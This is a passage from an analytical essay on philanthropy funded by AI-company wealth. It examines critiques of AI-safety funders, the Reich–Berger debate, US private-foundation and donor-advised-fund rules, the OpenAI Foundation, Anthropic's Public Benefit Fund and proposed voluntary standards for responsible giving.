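The newspaper's best evidence of planning concerns Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the announcement appeared on X. Somebody clearly arranged the publicity in advance, as people often do when they have news to announce. The timing doesn't show that a funder directed it, and nobody could have planned the campaign around a break-in by OpenAI's agents before the break-in happened.

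Ties between people and organizations are so easy to find that they prove little. Peter Thiel co-founded both The Stanford Review and Palantir, whose chief technology officer was attacking the same movement that autumn. This is not evidence that Thiel or Palantir was involved in the article, though it would look suspicious by the article's method.

Some critics also make nearly opposite accusations. Elmore thinks Coefficient Giving protects Anthropic from people who want to stop it, while Sacks thinks the same network wants to restrict the industry. Both could be right only if the funders favoured rules that burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Zvi replies that companies seeking such an advantage wouldn't discourage their own employees from talking about existential risk. This is a fair point, though a company might want regulation and still prefer to control who speaks about it.

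The funders should take one charge in the attacks seriously, because a small group of rich donors does have unusual influence over how the country discusses AI.

### Reich and Berger on private power

In the debate that Asterisk published, Rob Reich defined big philanthropy as the use of private assets for public influence. He considers it a form of power, which in a democracy deserves scrutiny even when the person using it is generous. He asks why the public should give donors tax subsidies, allow them permanent foundations and require very little accountability so that they can act on their personal view of the good. His objection applies even to donors who have good motives and own no shares in AI companies.

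Reich gives the example of Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising, liked it, and decided to try it in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but he can't get schools to test them.

He does think large donors have a proper role. They can pay for long experiments that markets and elected governments won't risk, collect evidence, and then ask the public to adopt what works. If a legislature approves the project, it gains a legitimacy that the donor's money can't provide.

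Berger approaches philanthropy from the individual's point of view. He came to it through Peter Singer's question about what each person owes to others, and first worked with people who gave hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. He sees a large gift as coming from the same wish to improve the world, and he thinks that demanding a public justification for it leaves too little room for personal freedom.

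His stronger argument is that philanthropy can benefit those whom markets and elections fail to serve even when both work as intended. People who need a malaria vaccine mostly can't vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. People who would move to a city if it built more housing can't vote in that city's elections, and farm animals can't vote at all. A philanthropist who waited for majority support would neglect all of them too.

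Reich accepts that his theory was made for a single democratic country and doesn't apply easily to global aid. But he thinks lasting solutions need a working state to take them over, and he calls humanitarian giving a worthy Band-Aid. He and Berger agree more than their starting points suggest. Berger also thinks the tax rules favour the rich too much, because donors avoid capital gains tax on donated shares that have risen in value and those in the top bracket get the largest subsidy per dollar given.

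Berger's argument only partly applies to AI safety. Future generations can't vote, and neither can most people outside the United States whom an American AI company might endanger. But American voters would die in a catastrophe too, and they can vote for politicians who promise to prevent one. Philanthropy on their behalf has to be justified by Reich's other argument, that donors can act before governments are ready. Berger says much the same when he suggests that regulators could later hire the experts whom philanthropy has trained.

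Reich's warning applies most strongly to donors who try to change public policy. But lobbyists have to persuade elected politicians, which is roughly the test he wants donors to pass, and the public doesn't subsidise their work through the tax deduction. When a shareholder in an AI company makes a tax-deductible gift to the group that evaluates the company, the public subsidises the gift even though nobody votes on it.

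Large and small donors probably do often have the same motives, as Berger says, but their gifts have different effects. If someone who gives METR $50 stops giving, nothing changes, whereas Coefficient Giving could decide whether Redwood survives. When a donor owns part of a company under evaluation, outsiders should be able to see who paid, what the donor owns and whether the donor had any say in the findings, even if the donor's motives are good.

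Disclosure alone won't persuade people who distrust the whole arrangement. Priya Shanker, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, argues that new donors should share some control with the people their money affects, for instance through governing bodies that can hold a project to account. For AI evaluation, that could mean a board on which neither the donors nor the companies have a majority. Such a board would slow decisions, and donors who expect an intelligence explosion by 2028 will dislike that.

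## Laws, codes and guides for responsible giving

The legal form that holds a donor's money largely determines how much outsiders can learn about the donor and whether anyone can make the donor give. US law is strict about private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company. It has fewer requirements for donor-advised funds and other public charities, and very few for an ordinary company that plans to give money away. None of the large pools of AI wealth is in a private foundation, so none has a minimum payout.

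### Private foundations

Congress wrote special rules for private foundations in 1969. They are in chapter 42 of the tax title of the U.S. Code (2014). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces them mainly by taxing foundations, their donors and their managers for each breach.

#### The 5 percent payout

The U.S. Code sets a foundation's minimum yearly payout at 5 percent of the market value of its assets, excluding assets it uses directly for charitable work, such as a laboratory it runs. According to PolicyRisk, grants, reasonable administrative costs and investments with a charitable purpose all count towards the minimum.

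A foundation with $1 billion must therefore give about $50 million for 2027. Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* (2015), it has until the end of 2028 to do so. If it has given only $20 million by then, it owes a 30 percent tax on the missing $30 million, or $9 million, and owes it again for each year the shortfall continues. The IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* describes a second tax, equal to the whole shortfall, if the foundation doesn't make up the shortfall within 90 days of a notice.

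The rule leaves donors free to give early. If the same foundation gives $90 million for 2027, it can carry the extra $40 million forward for up to five years and might need to give only $10 million for 2028. It can also set money aside for certain major projects for up to 60 months.

But the minimum is low for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon. A foundation that earns 7 percent a year and gives away 5 percent does not shrink. The required payout also falls with the assets, so an 80 percent crash would eventually cut it from $50 million to $10 million when grantees needed the money most.

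The IRS sometimes punishes foundations that pay out less than the required minimum. Ezel's *Determination Letter 202550030* (2025) summarises a case in which the IRS revoked the tax exemption of a foundation that had paid out only a small fraction of its minimum. The foundation became liable for income tax and still had to follow the private foundation rules.

#### Self-dealing

A foundation generally can't do business with its insiders, who include its managers, its large donors, their close relatives and companies they control. The IRS's *Acts of self-dealing by private foundation* lists sales and leases of property, loans, and transfers of the foundation's assets for an insider's benefit. These deals are usually barred even at a fair price, but a foundation may pay an insider a reasonable salary for professional work.

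Suppose a donor rents an office to their own foundation for $500,000 a year. At the rates in the IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing*, the donor owes 10 percent of one year's rent, or $50,000, for each year until they undo the deal. If they never undo it, they owe another 200 percent, or $1 million. A manager who knowingly approved the lease owes 5 percent, which would be $25,000 but is capped at $20,000.

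These rules cover deals that benefit insiders directly. They wouldn't normally stop a foundation with large holdings of Anthropic shares from funding a group that evaluates Anthropic's models, even though a lenient evaluation could make the shares more valuable.

#### Business holdings and risky investments

A foundation and its insiders together can usually own no more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares. The limit rises to 35 percent if unrelated people control the company. A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift generally has five years to get rid of the excess.

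The law also taxes investments that jeopardize a foundation's charitable work. It doesn't ban any type of investment outright, but the IRS looks closely at practices such as buying shares with borrowed money. The rule covers investments that the foundation's managers choose to make, not shares that a donor gave, so a foundation could legally keep nearly all its wealth in donated Anthropic stock.

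#### Grants to bodies that are not charities

A private foundation can fund a company or a foreign group that isn't a recognised charity, but it has to supervise the money. For a $200,000 grant to a startup that makes security tools for AI laboratories, it would have to:

1. investigate the startup before paying;
2. sign an agreement that limits the money to charitable purposes and requires the startup to return anything it misuses;
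3. collect regular reports on the spending;
4. report the grant to the IRS.

If the foundation skipped these steps, it would owe a 20 percent tax, or $40,000. The IRS must also approve its selection procedure before it can give individuals money for study or travel. These requirements are manageable for a large grant but a heavy burden for one of $15,000, the average at Manifund. That partly explains why small, fast grants tend to go through a host charity.

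### Four ways to hold the money

| Vehicle | Minimum payout | What the public can see | Who can enforce the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private foundation | About 5 percent of assets a year | Its assets, managers and every grant, in a yearly tax return | The IRS and state attorneys general |
| Donor-advised fund | None | The sponsor's grants and totals, but not which account paid for what | The IRS and state attorneys general, mostly through the sponsor |
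| Public charity | None | Its finances and larger US grants, but usually not its donors' names | The IRS and state attorneys general |
| Company that the donor owns | None | Only what the owner publishes or has to disclose for other reasons | The owner and, in some cases, the owner's shareholders |

The last column doesn't list recipients or ordinary members of the public. If a donor leaves money in an account, a charity that expected a grant from it usually can't sue.

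Legal ownership also matters less in practice than the table suggests. When someone puts shares into a donor-advised fund, the charity that runs the account (the sponsor) owns them, and the donor can recommend grants but not make them. But donors can keep other powers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable rights to vote 4.6 million Anthropic shares that donor-advised funds own. These shares were worth about $384 million at the listing price. A fund set up by Reed Hastings, an Anthropic director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the listing. Anthropic's prospectus includes both arrangements because the two men are insiders, but it would not include an ordinary employee's account.

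### The dispute over donor-advised funds

In the Asterisk debate, Rob Reich called donor-advised funds a scandal. They have no deadline for giving, and the sponsor earns fees on whatever stays in the account.

Alexander Berger considers the accounts a moderate problem, less serious than the other tax breaks for rich donors. He points out that they pay out an average of around 20 percent a year, and he estimates their total assets at about $300 billion, or half of what Americans give in a year.

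The 20 percent average doesn't resolve Reich's complaint. Suppose Ana and Ben each have $10 million in an account, and the investments don't grow. Ana gives away $4 million a year and puts in another $4 million, while Ben neither gives nor adds anything.

| | Ana | Ben | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance in January | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Grants during the year | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
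| Payout rate | 40 percent | 0 percent | 20 percent |
| New donations | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| Balance in December | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |

The same thing can happen every year for 30 years, with the average staying at 20 percent and no charity getting a dollar from Ben. At a hypothetical fee of 0.5 percent, the sponsor earns $50,000 a year from his account. If Ana stopped adding money, her account would earn the sponsor only $30,000 the next year, so a sponsor might not hurry donors to give.

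Nobody outside the industry knows how many donor-advised fund accounts pay out little or nothing, because sponsors publish only totals. A figure for each account, even without names, would settle most of the argument. Berger's average shows that donor-advised funds as a whole do pay out money to charities. But the Anthropic employees' pledges and match, at about $66 billion, could increase the total in these accounts by a fifth, and the new donors are younger and busier than most, so past averages may not describe them well.

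In 2021, two US senators introduced a bill that would have given donors the immediate income tax deduction only if the money left the account within 15 years, but it didn't pass. Even under that limit, an employee who opened an account in 2027 could wait until 2042 to give the money away.

A minimum payout for foundations wouldn't always help either, because a private foundation can usually count a payment to a donor-advised fund towards its required 5 percent.

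### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, despite its name. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported in January that all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board.

Public charities normally have to show broad public support, which is difficult for the foundation because nearly all its wealth is shares in a single company. If it became a private foundation, as Berger expects, it would have to give away 5 percent of its assets a year, or $6.5 billion at the $130 billion valuation that The Chronicle of Philanthropy uses. Its 26 percent stake in the company would also exceed the usual limit on business holdings, so it would probably have to sell or give away some shares. The foundation therefore has good reasons to remain a public charity if it can.

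The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, with conditions. Under Delaware's conditions, the foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, a rule that OpenAI also put in the company's charter, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, and OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before it makes major changes to its governance.

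These conditions protect the foundation's control of the company but do little to regulate its giving. They don't appear to set a minimum for grants or a date for spending the promised $25 billion. Reich pointed out that the foundation could meet a promise to give $1 billion in 2026 by moving the money to a donor-advised fund. Berger doubted that it would, and nothing suggests that it has.

California has required more in the past. When nonprofit health insurers there became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the state made them preserve their charitable assets in new foundations, such as the California Endowment, whose boards were separate from the companies. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI and its foundation, by contrast, are tied together "at the ankles". Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, sees an advantage in the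 link because the foundation has more to give when the company does well. That is true, but a foundation with a separate board could own the same shares, so this advantage doesn't require nearly the same people to run both.

More than 60 organisations have joined the Eyes on OpenAI coalition to press for more independence. The foundation gave one of them, PICO California, $450,000 with no unusual limits on advocacy, and PICO planned to keep pressing it. But OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including coalition members, for internal communications in its legal fight with Elon Musk. Outsiders can watch a charity for breaches, but this is much harder if they have to pay lawyers.

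### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic set up its fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that this form makes it easier to combine different kinds of giving. The fund could pay displaced workers directly, for example, without asking the IRS to approve how it selects them. Anthropic also gets no charitable deduction for moving shares into the fund, only for later gifts to charities, so taxpayers have not yet subsidised the fund.

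The drawback of this freedom is that no law requires the fund to give anything. *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the fund holds 846,840,960 shares. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), they were worth about $75 billion. A private foundation of that size would have to give almost $3.8 billion a year.

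The board's optional additions could raise the fund's stake to about 11 percent of the company if the share price rises by 50 percent three times, to 3.4 times its starting level, but the board can also add nothing. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted in October that Anthropic had not said how it would govern the fund, who could receive money, or when.

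Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated mission. Shareholders with at least 2 percent of the stock, or $2 million of it, can sue the directors for neglecting that duty, which provides some outside pressure. At the listing price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, and several investors can combine theirs to reach it. But these investors mostly gain if the money stays in the company, and a worker who lost a job to AI can't sue to make the fund pay. Courts have also issued very few rulings on what the duty requires.

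The Long-Term Benefit Trust might do more. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trustees have no financial interest in the company and generally choose a majority of its board. They could replace directors who leave the fund unused, but they don't manage the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts how far they can hold it to account.

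Disclosure is mostly up to Anthropic. It plans to report on its progress every year, beginning with its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). That is more than Delaware law requires, which is a report every two years and no independent audit. But experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Boston 25 News). A list of the fund's grants, with dates and amounts, would be more useful to outsiders than another measure of benefit.

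### Voluntary standards

Since the law places few limits on most of the new money, responsible giving depends largely on what donors and charities choose to do. *Preparing for a Flush Future* (Anschell, 2026) gives the most direct advice on conduct. Sam Anschell works at Coefficient Giving but wrote it in a personal capacity, mainly for charities and people in effective altruism. Fundraisers, advisers and critics of philanthropy have made other proposals.

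| Standard | Who proposed it | Problem it addresses | Who follows it | Would outsiders notice a breach? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better compliance and vetting of hires | Anschell | One group's misconduct hurts the rest | Unknown | Usually only after a scandal |
| Published priorities and grants | OpenAI's advisory commission, which urged more openness | Others can't check or complement hidden giving | Manifund; Coefficient Giving in part | Yes if there is no list, rarely if one grant is missing |
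| Conflict-of-interest policies | Anschell, among others | Staff may favour friends or their own investments | Coefficient Giving and METR | Rarely, because declarations are private |
| Checks on grantees | Congress for private foundations, funders for themselves | Fraud and misuse of grants | Manifund and Lightcone Commons, among others | Only if something goes wrong |
| A spending deadline or high yearly rate | Reich, for the yearly rate | Money sits idle | The Gates Foundation, which plans to finish by 2045 | Yes, if the donor publishes balances |
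| Irrevocable transfer to an independent foundation | MacAskill | Donors change their minds | California's converted health insurers, by law | Yes for the transfer, less so for independence |
| GiveDirectly as a default | Reich | Donors can't decide | No donor known | Only if the donor announced it |

#### Integrity

Anschell argues that a movement's reputation is a commons. If one charity hires someone with a history of harassment, 50 other charities may lose donations and recruits in the resulting scandal. The charity that skipped the background check suffers only part of the harm, so it will tend to spend too little on checks. More money makes the problem worse because the movement has more to lose and attracts more press attention.

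Anschell also suggests the "New York Times test", asking how an action would look in the newspaper. This is an easy way to catch an undisclosed romance between a grantmaker and a grantee, but a poor guide to which causes deserve money, because a grant for shrimp welfare may look ridiculous in a headline and still be a good one. The test also doesn't restrain people who are confident that no reporter will find out, and FTX's donors had excellent press for a long time.

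*Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns against dishonest fundraising by charities that want the Anthropic employees' money, and against every charity pitching the employees directly. Each pitch may be reasonable by itself, but an employee who gets 200 of them may stop answering. Charities could agree to send their proposals through a few advisers or funds, but that would give those advisers even more influence, and a charity that broke the agreement might raise the most money.

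#### Openness about grants

A published list of grants helps other donors find work that nobody has funded, and helps critics check for favouritism. Tax returns are a partial substitute, but they arrive late. The OpenAI Foundation's filing for 2025 became news only towards the end of 2026, when the foundation had already approved another $1 billion in grants.

Some secrecy is reasonable, such as when a grantee works on biological weapons or could face retaliation from a government. A funder can still publish the total of its confidential grants and its reasons for withholding them. If Coefficient Giving did this, outsiders would at least know how much of its AI giving is missing from the $400 million it listed for 2025.

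#### Speed

Reich wants anyone who must use a donor-advised fund to give away perhaps 10 or 20 percent of it each year. At 15 percent, with no growth, an employee with $9 million in the fund would give $1.35 million in the first year and have about $1.8 million left after ten. That is much faster than a typical foundation gives, but still too slow for someone convinced that the crucial decisions will come by 2030. If the shares rise by 20 percent a year, the account will keep growing despite the grants.

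A percentage or a deadline can also push donors to make weak grants when good charities can't grow fast enough. Donors can borrow a solution from the foundation rules and set money aside for a named project, with a date by which they will spend it or release it for something else. If they publish the date, outsiders can tell whether the money is being held for a purpose or sitting idle.

Foundation associations have said little about how fast donors should spend AI wealth. The nearest precedent is a pledge hosted by the Council on Foundations, an American association of grantmakers, in March 2020. Hundreds of foundations promised to loosen restrictions on existing grants, speed up payments and ask for less paperwork during the pandemic. The pledge was a better standard than most because grantees could easily see whether a funder kept it. But it dealt with an emergency that had already begun,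 and it mainly helped charities that already had a funder. There seems to be no similar code for donors who expect an emergency and have not yet chosen any grantees.

#### Giving up control

Will MacAskill's suggestion of an irrevocable transfer addresses a different risk, that the donor will later want the money back. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each of Anthropic's founders can sell or give away 98 percent of the stock they held at the listing before losing their vote in the special share that carries 50.1 percent of shareholder votes. The founders could therefore use such a transfer to keep their 80 percent pledge in full and still control the company, so fear of losing control is a weak excuse for waiting, at least once the lock-up ends.

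The transfer is easy to verify, but it is harder to judge whether the new foundation is independent. A board of the donor's friends can meet every legal requirement and still do what the donor wants. Outsiders can ask how many directors work for the donor or the company, who can dismiss them, and whether the directors are free to sell the shares. The California health foundations would do well on the first question, but the OpenAI Foundation would do badly.

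#### A default for undecided donors

Reich's suggestion of GiveDirectly would work best with a deadline. An employee could decide in January 2027 that any of that year's $1 million they haven't allocated by December 31 will go to GiveDirectly. They could still give all of it to AI safety, but would have a reason to decide before the year ends.

A donor who cares mainly about existential risk gives up a lot under the default, because cash transfers do nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe. They also fall well below the bar that Coefficient Giving uses for global health. Reich would be equally happy with any charity that GiveWell recommends, and choosing one is probably better for most donors and takes no more effort. A donor who is sure about the cause but not about the grants could instead name a pooled AI safety fund, provided it has the staff to spend the money. Unless the donor instructs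 the account's sponsor, the default is only a resolution that the donor can break on January 1 without anyone else knowing.
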